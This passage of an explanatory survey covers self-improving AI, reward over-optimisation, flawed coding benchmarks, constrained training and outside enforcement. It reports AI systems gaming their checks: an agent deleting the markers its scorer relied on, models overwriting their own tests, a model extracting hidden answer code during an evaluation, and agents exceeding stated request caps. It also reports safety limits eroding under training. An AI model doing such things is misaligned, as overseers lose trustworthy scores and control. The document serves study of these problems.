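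Other fixed criteria stay useful for longer. If the objective is to sort a large list as fast as possible, a program that takes 50 seconds beats one that takes 100, and one that takes 25 beats both. Every task has some minimum running time, but developers usually don't know what it is and may never reach it. Solving open mathematical problems, with a proof checker to verify the proofs, is also a lasting objective, but it gives little guidance to a system that can't yet solve any of them.

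### Harder tasks under the same rule

An objective stays useful only if the tasks get harder as the system improves. The system can help supply these tasks without gaining control over what counts as success, as long as the same fixed rule applies to every task. POET meets this condition because its robots have to reach the end of each course with a score of 230, whatever the course looks like.

The system also needs a continuing supply of new tasks. The original POET described each course with a few numbers, such as the height of stumps and the width of gaps, and it ran out of new challenges after about 20,000 rounds. Enhanced POET uses small neural networks to generate the terrain, which allows far more varied shapes. It also measures how different two courses are by comparing how the robots rank on each. For example, a robot that walks with one leg raised wastes energy and ranks last on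 flat ground, but it may rank first among high stumps.

Wang and colleagues tracked progress by counting new courses that the system created and later solved. A course counted only if it was neither too easy nor too hard when judged against every robot from the run so far, including robots on retired courses. This prevents a system from appearing to progress because its current robots can no longer solve old courses. In Enhanced POET, the count rose almost steadily for all 60,000 rounds, slowing slightly after 30,000.

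The count alone doesn't prove that the courses got harder, so Wang and colleagues tested two standard training methods on courses from the early, middle and late parts of five runs. They gave each method as much computation as POET had used on the same course. The standard methods could solve early courses but did significantly worse than POET on middle and late ones. This is good evidence that a system can make its own tasks harder under a fixed rule and keep solving them, though it comes only from a simulated world of walking robots. Wang and colleagues expect that even Enhanced POET will eventually run out of new courses that its robot could physically cross.

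The same condition is harder to meet in programming. If the coding agent invents new problems and writes the tests for them, it writes part of the criterion, and a careless test could accept a wrong answer. Its owners could instead supply slow programs they know are correct. The agent would choose which one to speed up, and an outside procedure would check that the new version gives the same outputs on fresh inputs in less time. AlphaProof's training in mathematics was similar: it generated variations of hard problems and trained on them, while Lean checked every proof.

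Neither arrangement ensures that the new tasks are worth solving. A system could go on proving trivial variations of a theorem or speeding up programs that nobody uses. One safeguard is a separate set of problems that people care about and the system never trains on. If the system's scores rise on its own tasks but stay flat on this set, it isn't learning anything useful from the new tasks. A-Evolve-Training used external scores similarly when it stopped treating its internal metric as reliable. Once the system solves the separate set too, people have to write a harder one.

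## When scores rise and the intended ability does not

A system's scores on its own tasks can keep rising while its results on a separate set stay flat or fall, even if nobody changes the measure. Suppose a model writes several answers to each question and an automatic judge picks the one it scores highest. The judge usually scores better answers higher, but 1 in 1,000 answers contains a phrase that gets the top score and makes the answer worthless. With 10 answers per question, the phrase turns up for about 1% of questions, so the judge nearly always picks a good answer. With 100 answers it turns up for about 10% of questions, and with 10,000 for almost all of them. The average score of the chosen answers rises throughout. Their real quality rises at first, because the judge has more good answers to choose from, then collapses as the judge picks answers with the phrase more often.

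Picking the worthless phrase is reward hacking, which means scoring well on an objective in a way its designers did not intend. Over-optimisation means pushing a score so far that true performance falls. A self-improvement loop pushes the score harder whenever it makes more proposals or trains for longer.

### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall. Human labels for so many answers would have cost too much, so they used a model in place of people:

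1. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters defined the true score of every answer.
2. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers and marked the better one in each.
3. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict those choices.
4. The researchers optimised a language model against a proxy, either by picking the best of $n$ answers or by reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score as they went.

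They measured how far the optimised model had moved from the starting one by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between them. For best-of-$n$ selection, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this is $d - 0.1d^2$. The true reward peaks at 2.5 when $d = 5$ and returns to zero at $d = 10$, where the optimised system is no better than the one it started from. These constants only illustrate the shape. Reaching $d = 5$ would take the best of about 200 billion answers, while the largest experiment used 60,000, or $d \approx 3.2$. That experiment was a real test, though, because the researchers had chosen the formula using data only up to $n = 1{,}000$. For reinforcement learning, the best fit was $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, with different constants.

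Ordinary random error can't explain the fall in the true score. If the proxy equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true score, then on average half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in the true score, however strongly the search optimizes the proxy. For the true score to fall, the proxy must make unusually large errors or be wrong about unusual answers that the search tends to find, like the worthless phrase.

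Better proxies delay the fall. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score, but they had no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. If true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

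Here $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of possible answers relevant to a given question. The second term arises because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and the best of many normal draws lies only a few standard deviations above the average. The limit is about $3.7\sigma$ with 1,000 relevant answers and about $5.3\sigma$ with a million, so a thousand times as much data raises it by only about 40%. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\ln(pM)$, moving further from the starting model can't raise the limit and risks over-optimisation.

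In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model supplied 600 to 300,000 comparisons to much smaller proxies. The best gain did grow about as slowly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$, although $\ln M$ fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted stored answers rather than training a model, and their theory assumes that the comparisons were chosen in advance. A loop that keeps collecting judgements on its newest outputs could improve further. But the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes research in which retraining reward models on new human feedback slowed over-optimisation but helped less each time.

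Training directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of curve with this method, and correcting for answer length did not remove it.

### Larger models

Making the optimised model larger did little to prevent over-optimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same distance from the starting model, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for medical questions, where a weak judge checked answers against a list of criteria. Models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all learned to exploit the judge. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that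 a stronger panel of judges rejected rose by about 25 percentage points at every size, although the panel also gave the larger models more credit. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a better reward and a larger model each reduced hacking, but the hacking rate was still 11.9% with the best combination.

Other studies find less hacking in more capable models. *SpecBench* (2026) has coding agents build software from a specification and measures how much better they do on visible tests than on held-out ones. This gap was larger for weaker models and for more complex tasks. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model could earn reward either by producing a counterexample that passed a program's check or by claiming, truthfully or not, that none existed. Models that were better at producing counterexamples bluffed less.

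These findings are compatible if models exploit a score mostly when a task is hard to solve honestly. *EvilGenie* (2025) found far more hacking on ambiguous programming problems than on clear ones, though it had only nine ambiguous problems. It found no significant trend in hacking over time and could not rule out that hacking had moved to harder tasks. A more capable model may therefore hack less on a fixed set of tasks. This helps a self-improvement loop less, because the loop needs harder tasks to keep improving.

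### Exact checkers

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) shows, in a narrow setting, that an exact checker removes one cause of over-optimisation. Models with 4 billion parameters explained the decisions of a rule-based program, so the researchers could calculate exactly whether each reason a model gave had mattered to the decision. They trained some models on this exact reward and others on deliberately degraded versions of it. In every replication, models trained on a version that gave credit too readily earned a lower true reward than models trained on the exact one. But when the exact reward covered only the final outcome, the models soon earned nearly all of it and had little left to learn from.

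When a checker is inexact, the pattern of its errors matters more than their number. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of RLVR studies, finds that random errors mostly delay learning. In one study, most models still learned with 40% of the verdicts flipped, although one collapsed at 30%. Errors that a model can exploit do more damage. In another study, which used a language model as the judge, 94% of outputs were the phrase "Thought Process:" by the end of training. In a third, training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, and 88% of the wrongly accepted outputs were empty. An empty output can pass on every problem, while a correct answer passes on only one, which may be why training spreads the exploit so quickly.

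Even an exact checker verifies only what its designers asked for, so an incomplete measure, a checker that makes mistakes, and a system that can influence its own score need separate remedies.

### A measure that omits something

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal questions with a reward for surface features of the text and no penalty for avoiding an answer. The paper proves that never committing to a conclusion is the best policy under such a reward. The trained model wrote longer answers with more citations and jargon, and seldom reached a conclusion. The researchers had built a diagnostic score to catch this behaviour, but it failed to do so.

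On 84 held-out questions, the share of responses in the required format fell by 79 percentage points, which accounts for the whole drop in accuracy. On the few questions the model still answered, accuracy rose by 10 points, so it may have kept its legal ability but stopped using it. Many responses reached the length limit, so some may have been cut off before the conclusion. In either case, calculating the reward more accurately would not help, because the reward left out what mattered.

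### A checker with errors

Suppose the coding agent solves a problem correctly in 20% of its attempts, and the tests accept every correct solution and 5% of the wrong ones. Of 100 attempts, 20 correct and 4 wrong solutions pass, so 83% of passing solutions are correct. Retrying until a solution passes can't raise that percentage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites earlier research that found this limit in widely used programming tests.

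Tests can also reject correct work. SWE-bench Verified, which the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments used, has 500 problems that experts had screened. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test, for example, required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The audit covered only difficult problems, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the 82 flawed problems alone make up 16% of it.

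Such flaws let a model score higher by remembering the original solution. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the reference fix or specific wording from some of the problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled release notes that mentioned a parameter the tests required but the description didn't ask for. Memory alone can't easily explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain, because its first and last agents used the same frozen model.

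OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A human-supervised automated review flagged 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and a panel of engineers flagged 34.1%. A separate audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

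If no model could pass the 27.4% of tasks that are broken, the highest possible score would be 72.6%, well below the 80.3% that one model achieved. Some of the broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes, and models may have passed others by guessing or by finding the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from a project's history. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% after the coding company Cursor blocked access to that history and restricted internet access. Some of the drop may have come from losing access to legitimate documentation.

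### A score the system can influence

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to fix a problem with its language model, which sometimes made up a tool's results without running the tool. They scored each agent from 0 to 2, partly by checking its output for markers that revealed made-up results. One agent scored 1.67 by finding real ways to reduce the problem. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the markers the check relied on, but it still had the original problem.

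The researchers had told the agents not to change the markers, but the agents' own code produced them. The scoring rule was fixed, but the agents controlled part of the evidence it used. Hiding the checking code made gaming less frequent but didn't prevent this case. A search that kept only the highest-scoring agent would have kept the cheating agent instead of the one that had made real progress.

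*Checking the Checkers* also covers a study in which models under training could overwrite their own tests. Two of eight models trained only by reinforcement learning learned to do so, and at its peak, hacking affected 80% to 90% of attempts. Hacking can also return after it seems to have stopped. A model's early attempts can fail and it can stop trying, only for later attempts to succeed. This happens most easily when reward for honest work is scarce.

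### A gain that nobody can read

Cheating can also make it impossible to tell how much a system has improved. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

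| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This may understate the model's capability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. When METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

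Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The highest figure is about 24 times as long, so the same test results are consistent with either no advance on Opus 4.6 or an enormous one. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

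A loop that selected versions by such a measure would have the same difficulty. METR believes that prompts and the wording of tasks can also affect how often a model cheats, so one version may appear better than another only because its instructions discouraged cheating less.

### What the remedies achieve

Some of SpecBench's agents wrote lookup tables of the answers to visible tests, which hidden tests expose. Selecting by hidden-test scores can also reduce hacking, as it did for AIDE². But *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that a program which passes visible tests and fails hidden ones may just have an unintentional bug. Hidden tests can also still produce the false acceptances discussed earlier, which come from chance and from reusing the same tests.

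Hiding tests can also withhold useful information. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), coding agents worked through a series of requests on the same software. Leaving the tests from earlier requests visible raised pass rates by 4 to 5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. Those tests helped the agents avoid breaking existing features and revealed names and conventions that later tests relied on. The grading system in *FrogNano* (2026) instead guards against tampering. It discards an agent's changes to the graded test files and restores the originals before running them, so editing those files can't change the agent's score.

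Using several checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. If two checkers each accept 5% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, only 0.25% of wrong answers pass both. Aouad and colleagues cite research in which combining several reward models reduced reward hacking without eliminating it. Yang and colleagues warn that correlated errors become more likely as feedback depends less on independent evidence. Another option is to audit a sample of the checker's decisions. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model's reward rose while its correctness fell, and a correction based on audits reversed the decline.

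Penalties for distance from the starting model appear to achieve less. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty let the model reach a higher proxy score at a given distance, but the gold score at that distance was no better. The penalty worked like stopping training early, although they caution that this result may depend on their settings. A small, well-targeted change can greatly alter behaviour within a tight KL limit. Since the gain can't exceed $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, a tight limit also blocks large genuine improvements.

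Early stopping works if something other than the training score shows when to stop. In the rubric experiments, training to the weak judge's highest score left the stronger panel's reward between 0.45% and 1.81% below its best in the run. With the paper's own stopping rule, the shortfall was at most 0.13%. The rule helped, but the losses were small even without it, and early stopping can only preserve gains the model has already made.

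### When a fixed criterion still binds

No imperfect score is safe under every kind of optimisation. Aouad and colleagues cite a result by Skalse and colleagues that a nontrivial proxy for the true reward can be unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as that reward. In practice, a proxy needs to be right only about the systems a search can reach. A flaw does no harm if no candidate exploits it, but a more capable search may later find one that does.

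A fixed criterion can therefore become less reliable as tasks get harder. If the tests accept 5% of wrong solutions and the agent is right 20% of the time, 83% of the solutions that pass are correct. On harder problems, where the agent is right 1% of the time, only 17% of the solutions that pass the same tests are correct. The tests would have to accept no more than about 0.2% of wrong solutions to bring that figure back to 83%.

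A fixed criterion keeps its intended meaning as a system grows more capable only if false passes stay rarer than real successes on the hardest tasks the system attempts. The system must also be unable to alter the evidence behind its score, and the score must include anything important that the system could sacrifice to raise it. Lean can meet the first requirement even for very hard theorems, because the error rate of a sound proof checker doesn't rise with difficulty. A test suite usually can't, so its owners have to add better tests as the agent takes on harder work, even though the rule that the agent must pass the tests stays the same.

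## Whether limits on behaviour survive capability training, and what they cost

A constraint can't raise the best score a system can reach, and it often lowers it. Constrained optimisation puts a price on the difference. Suppose the coding agent may send requests to an outside documentation service, and with $x$ requests per problem it solves

$$R(x) = 40 + 8x - 0.4x^2$$

problems out of 100. It does best with 10 requests, which let it solve 80. Its owners want it to solve as many problems as possible with at most $d$ requests. The standard method combines the objective and the limit in one expression, the Lagrangian:

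$$\mathcal{L}(x, \lambda) = R(x) - \lambda\,(x - d), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is a penalty on each request. With a limit of $d = 5$ requests, the agent can solve 70 problems, and a penalty of 4 per request makes 5 requests its best choice even if nobody enforces the limit. For small changes, the multiplier is also the reward lost per unit when the owners tighten the limit. Going from 5 requests to 4 reduces the number of problems solved by 4.4, slightly more than 4, because each request they take away is worth more than the one before. With a limit of 12, the agent still makes only 10 requests, so the limit doesn't bind and the multiplier is 0.

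In constrained reinforcement learning, $R$ becomes the expected reward and $x$ the average of the quantity being limited, such as the share of attempts that break a rule. The training algorithm raises $\lambda$ while this average is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below. If $\lambda$ is positive, breaking the rule would earn more reward, so training without the penalty pushes the agent to exceed the limit. If $\lambda$ is zero, exceeding the limit would earn no extra reward, but training may still weaken the agent's compliance by accident.

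### When breaking the rule pays

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on tasks where breaking a stated rule could earn more reward than any permitted strategy. In one task, an agent completed jobs using its own computation and requests to an external service. The instructions capped the number of requests, but the service accepted more. Shen trained one copy of the model on the task reward alone and another with 1 subtracted from the reward for any attempt that broke a rule. This penalty stayed fixed during training, which makes the method simpler than the related Lagrangian one.

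| Result over 48 attempts | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the task without breaking a rule | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Share of the work done under the cap | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Share of the work done with more requests allowed | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Every copy received the same instructions, but stating the rule did not ensure compliance. The copy trained on task reward alone became more capable and less compliant. It did nearly all the work when it was allowed more requests, but it often exceeded the cap when one applied.

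The penalised copy did much less work under the cap, but some of the other copy's work was unauthorised. The last row, where both copies were allowed extra requests, gives a fairer estimate of how much the penalty reduced the work done. There the penalised copy did 0.965 of the work, compared with 0.999 for the other, so it was slightly too cautious. It still kept about four fifths of the gain from training.

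Shen shows that compliance is the best strategy when the penalty exceeds the gap between the best rule-breaking reward and the best permitted one. If those rewards are 0.95 and 0.70, the penalty must be more than 0.25. In a self-improvement loop, this gap may grow as a more capable agent finds violations with higher rewards, until a fixed penalty is too small. An adjustable penalty multiplier would rise to match, but only in response to detected violations. If the checks catch one violation in five, a penalty of 1 deters no more than a penalty of 0.2 that is always applied.

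Even when only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded violations, the model committed profitable violations in 97.9% of its capped attempts after 128 updates. Adding the penalty after a model had learned to break the rules only partly reversed this behaviour. The penalty's effect did carry over to other work, however. On 32 new tasks whose approval rules changed partway through, safe completion was 89.1% with the penalty and 53.1% without it, and both copies completed all the work.

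### Reasoning gains that leave refusals alone

In ordinary RLVR on maths problems, answering a harmful request earns nothing. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, argue that this kind of training therefore need not weaken refusals. In their theory, a model first picks a path, or pattern of reasoning, and then writes an answer along it. Path $r$ succeeds with probability $g(r)$ and is safe with probability $s(r)$. The ideal trained model multiplies each path's original probability by $w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$ and rescales, where $\beta$ is the price of moving away from the starting model. The change in average safety then satisfies

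$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[s]\big| \;\le\; \frac{|\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(s, w)|}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]}.$$

The covariance measures whether successful paths tend to be more or less safe than the others. Take two equally likely paths, one that always succeeds and one that always fails, with $\beta = 1$. Their weights are $e \approx 2.718$ and 1, so training raises the successful path's probability from 50% to about 73.1%. If both paths are safe 90% of the time, average safety stays at 0.9. If the successful path is safe 80% of the time and the failing one always, the average falls from 0.900 to

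$$0.731 \times 0.8 + 0.269 \times 1.0 \approx 0.854.$$

The fall of 0.046 is exactly what the formula gives, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the fall larger. Cho and colleagues trained their own models with values of 0.001 and 0.0001. At those values, the ideal model would always take the successful path and safety would fall to 0.800. They stopped training early, which should have kept their models well short of that ideal.

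If safety and success are independent, their covariance is zero and safety can't change. Independence is plausible for maths problems, because nearly every answer is safe however the model reaches it. But the danger lies in how the model responds to harmful requests. The theory treats each prompt separately, and a harmful request has no correct answer for the checker to reward, so the formula predicts no change there. A real network uses the same weights for maths and for refusals, so training on maths could damage refusals, which the theorem leaves out. For agents, independence can fail, as it did in Shen's tasks, where the most rewarding attempts broke the rules.

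The experiments are therefore more informative than the theorem. Cho and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models before and after RLVR on maths or programming, using 1,418 harmful prompts from five datasets. The share of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points after RLVR, but rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate worked solutions. Results on the largest set, 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, show how much the outcomes varied.

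| Starting model | Training | Harmful answers | Score on MATH500 (competition maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR | 26.1% to 28.2% | 64.6% to 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR | 62.6% to 52.6% | 63.6% to 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR | 14.3% to 17.1% | 77.2% to 76.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR | 9.9% to 15.7% | 81.6% to 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.9% to 27.5% | 81.6% to 93.2% |
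| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.9% to 50.3% | 81.6% to 91.6% |

Only Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on these prompts, and it had little room to get worse because it already answered most harmful requests before training. The instruction-tuned models, which their developers had taught to refuse, gave more harmful answers after training. The rise for the 32-billion-parameter model is too large to be chance, although its rate of harmful answers changed by no more than 2.5 points on the four smaller datasets.

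RLVR also barely improved the instruction-tuned models' maths, while SFT raised the larger one's score by 10 points or more. A method that changes a model less should also damage it less. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained a model on the same questions by both methods and found a similar difference, with SFT reaching 66.0% on AIME 2024 and reinforcement learning only 19.7%, though the two runs did not use equal computation. The best support for Cho and colleagues is the result for Qwen2.5-7B, which gained 13.6 points in maths while its rate of harmful answers rose by 2.1 points. That is a small increase for that gain, but this model had no safety training comparable to that of a deployed assistant.

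### Why other studies find erosion

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They compared instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with reasoning models from the same families, which developers had produced by SFT, reinforcement learning with GRPO, or distillation from a stronger model. The figures below are averages under neutral instructions.

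| Measure | Instruction-tuned | SFT | GRPO | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of the text | 17.7% | 41.9% | 31.4% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped answers | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Refusals of ordinary moral questions | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |

The SFT models did worst on toxicity and best on stereotypes, so a study that measured only one of these could reach opposite conclusions depending on which it measured. They also refused most ordinary moral questions and answered almost no factual ones correctly, which looks more like general damage than the loss of a particular limit. Distillation made models less likely to leak personal information.

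These results conflict with those of Cho and colleagues less than they seem to, because the two studies measured different things. A model can refuse harmful requests as often as before and still write more toxic text in response to prompts that elicit it. The starting points also differ. DeepScaleR, one of the GRPO models, began as a distilled reasoning model, so comparing it with an instruction-tuned model adds the effects of distillation to those of reinforcement learning. On the toxicity prompts, its KL divergence from the instruction-tuned model was about 346, compared with 357 for a distilled model, so most of the divergence may have arisen before reinforcement learning began.

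The content of the training matters too. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* found that after training on long maths solutions, models more often reasoned their way into complying with harmful requests. Persisting until they find an answer helps models in maths but is risky when they should refuse.

But reasoning ability does not by itself remove limits on behaviour. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models. It also found that later training and distillation may systematically weaken safety, and recommends making safety an explicit constraint or core objective at those stages. Shen's penalty is a small-scale test of that advice.

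### What it costs to put a limit back

Developers can also add safety training after making a model good at reasoning. Huang and colleagues (2025) called the resulting loss of ability the "safety tax". *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they fine-tuned a reasoning model on two safety datasets and found that better safety came with larger losses in general capability. The survey defines the tax as an inevitable loss.

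Later work suggests that at least part of the loss comes from the training method. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites research in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and reasoning ability. It also cites a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model generate its own safe examples instead of copying a teacher's. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) claims to remove the safety tax almost entirely by adjusting each safety update so that it doesn't disturb reasoning. These claims come from the methods' own developers.

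The safety tax differs from the multiplier because it compares two particular models, whereas the multiplier compares the best possible systems under slightly different limits. Clumsy fine-tuning can therefore make the tax far larger than the limit requires. If a better method removes most of the lost performance, the limit itself accounted for little of it. Learning the task and the limit together may be one such method, since Shen's penalised copy lost little performance on authorised work.

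### Agents that keep what they learn

A self-improving agent repeats such training many times or stores its experience for later use. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) introduced the term "misevolution" for unintended harmful changes caused by an agent's own improvement. Every model tested became less safe after training on self-generated data, and safety kept falling as training continued. One agent that initially avoided phishing websites lost this caution completely.

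Such changes can persist in memory, tools and workflows as well as in weights (*Safety in Embodied AI*, 2026). *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how this happens in memory. The agent saves interactions that received good feedback and retrieves similar ones to guide new decisions. A customer-service agent that earned top ratings by granting refunds might begin to grant refunds that its employer forbids. It doesn't break the rule on purpose at any step, but the feedback it saves doesn't include the rule.

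Safety lost as an agent learns doesn't seem to return on its own. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents learned from stored experience while they worked, and attacks on them soon succeeded more often. The success rate then levelled off, but no model regained its original safety. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety declined further.

*SEABench* (2026) compared agents that had evolved with copies that had not, over 3,435 attempts per group. The unevolved copies had 833 safety failures (24.3%) and the evolved ones 1,105 (32.2%), so evolution made an existing weakness worse. The evolved agents also completed more tasks in all but one combination of model and method, so capability and failures rose together. But the benchmark deliberately targets situations in which pleasing users leads to trouble later, so its results don't measure how often such failures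 happen in ordinary use.

All these agents learned from rewards or feedback that did not include safety, which fits Shen's results. Gong and colleagues call the gradual loss of a once reliable limit "safety-property erosion". They recommend adding security checks to the step that selects updates, and they leave open whether protections established at one point survive a long sequence of different changes.

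### Limits checked in every cycle

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) built such checks into an improvement loop in *SAHOO*. They ran Qwen3-8B for up to 20 cycles on each of 189 tasks, which were programming problems, school maths and questions that invite common misconceptions. In each cycle, the system checked a list of constraints, estimated the risk of losing earlier gains and calculated a Goal Drift Index. The index combines changes in the meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistical distribution of the outputs. A run stopped if the index passed 0.44.

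| Domain | Quality score | Relative gain | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 to 0.795 | 18.3% | 0 |
| Maths | 0.689 to 0.805 | 16.8% | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 to 0.704 | 3.8% | 170 |

The programming constraints required valid syntax and banned certain imports and hard-coded answers, all of which a program can check. Checking the truthfulness constraints took more judgement. Of the 170 violations, 91 were fabrications and 48 were cases of overconfidence. The limits held best in the domains where they could be specified exactly for a checker, and these domains also had the largest gains.

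Sahoo and colleagues also tracked a ratio that compares quality with drift. It started near 1, fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 by the second or third cycle and then stayed there. They conclude that early improvements require little drift and later ones require more. In their figures, drift relative to quality rises early and then levels off.

Some of the early fall may come from the measure itself, since drift from a starting point is bound to be small at first. The index also counts a change in an answer's meaning as drift even when a wrong answer becomes right. The evidence about late cycles is harder still to interpret, because the paper gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

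### Limits enforced outside the model

Training a limit into a model makes violations less likely, while enforcing it outside the model can make the forbidden action fail. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes an agent runtime called Antahkarana that enforces limits outside the model. The model can propose any action but can't carry it out. A separate component called the control ring examines each proposal and issues a single-use digital token for each action it approves. The tools do nothing without a matching token. The system can tighten its own policy automatically, but only a person can approve a change that loosens it.

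Soni tested the central rule, that no action goes ahead without a token, on a simplified model of the runtime. A program checked all 291 states the model could reach and found no violation. To show that the program could detect violations, Soni ran it on a deliberately broken version in which actions could bypass the ring, and it found a violation four steps long. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter language model, none of 432 attempts to trigger forbidden actions through injected instructions succeeded.

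The study then followed the runtime through six more releases, which added memory, parallel tool use, groups of agents and a self-improvement loop. Before each release, the new feature had to pass tests written in advance, and the original safety rules had to hold unchanged. Every release met both conditions, while the test suite grew from 122 tests to 563. In one run, the self-improvement loop raised a small model's accuracy on held-out questions from 20% to 70%. It rejected one candidate that only inflated the model's confidence and another that lowered accuracy. The controls added 0.021 milliseconds per request, or 0.008% of the total time.

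The releases mainly added features, though Soni describes them as more than a doubling of capability. The gain in accuracy comes from a single run. Soni wrote the runtime, the rules and the tests, and acknowledges that the results are self-graded. The 291 states do not include the learned risk score that the control ring uses. If that score is wrong, the ring can issue a valid token for a harmful action without violating any of the rules Soni verified.

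Even with these weaknesses, the evidence favours outside enforcement over trained limits for rules that must never fail. Shen's penalised copy broke a rule in 8.3% of capped attempts. If its attempts were independent, it would have about a 58% chance of breaking a rule at least once in ten tasks. Outside enforcement had no failures in 432 attacks, which suggests a failure rate below about 0.7% for attacks of that kind. The two experiments tested different things, so the figures are only a rough guide, but the reasons for the difference apply beyond these experiments. Further training and new memories can alter a trained limit, but they don't change what a tool does when a token is missing. This agrees with the theorem that no rule inside rewritable code is unconditionally safe.

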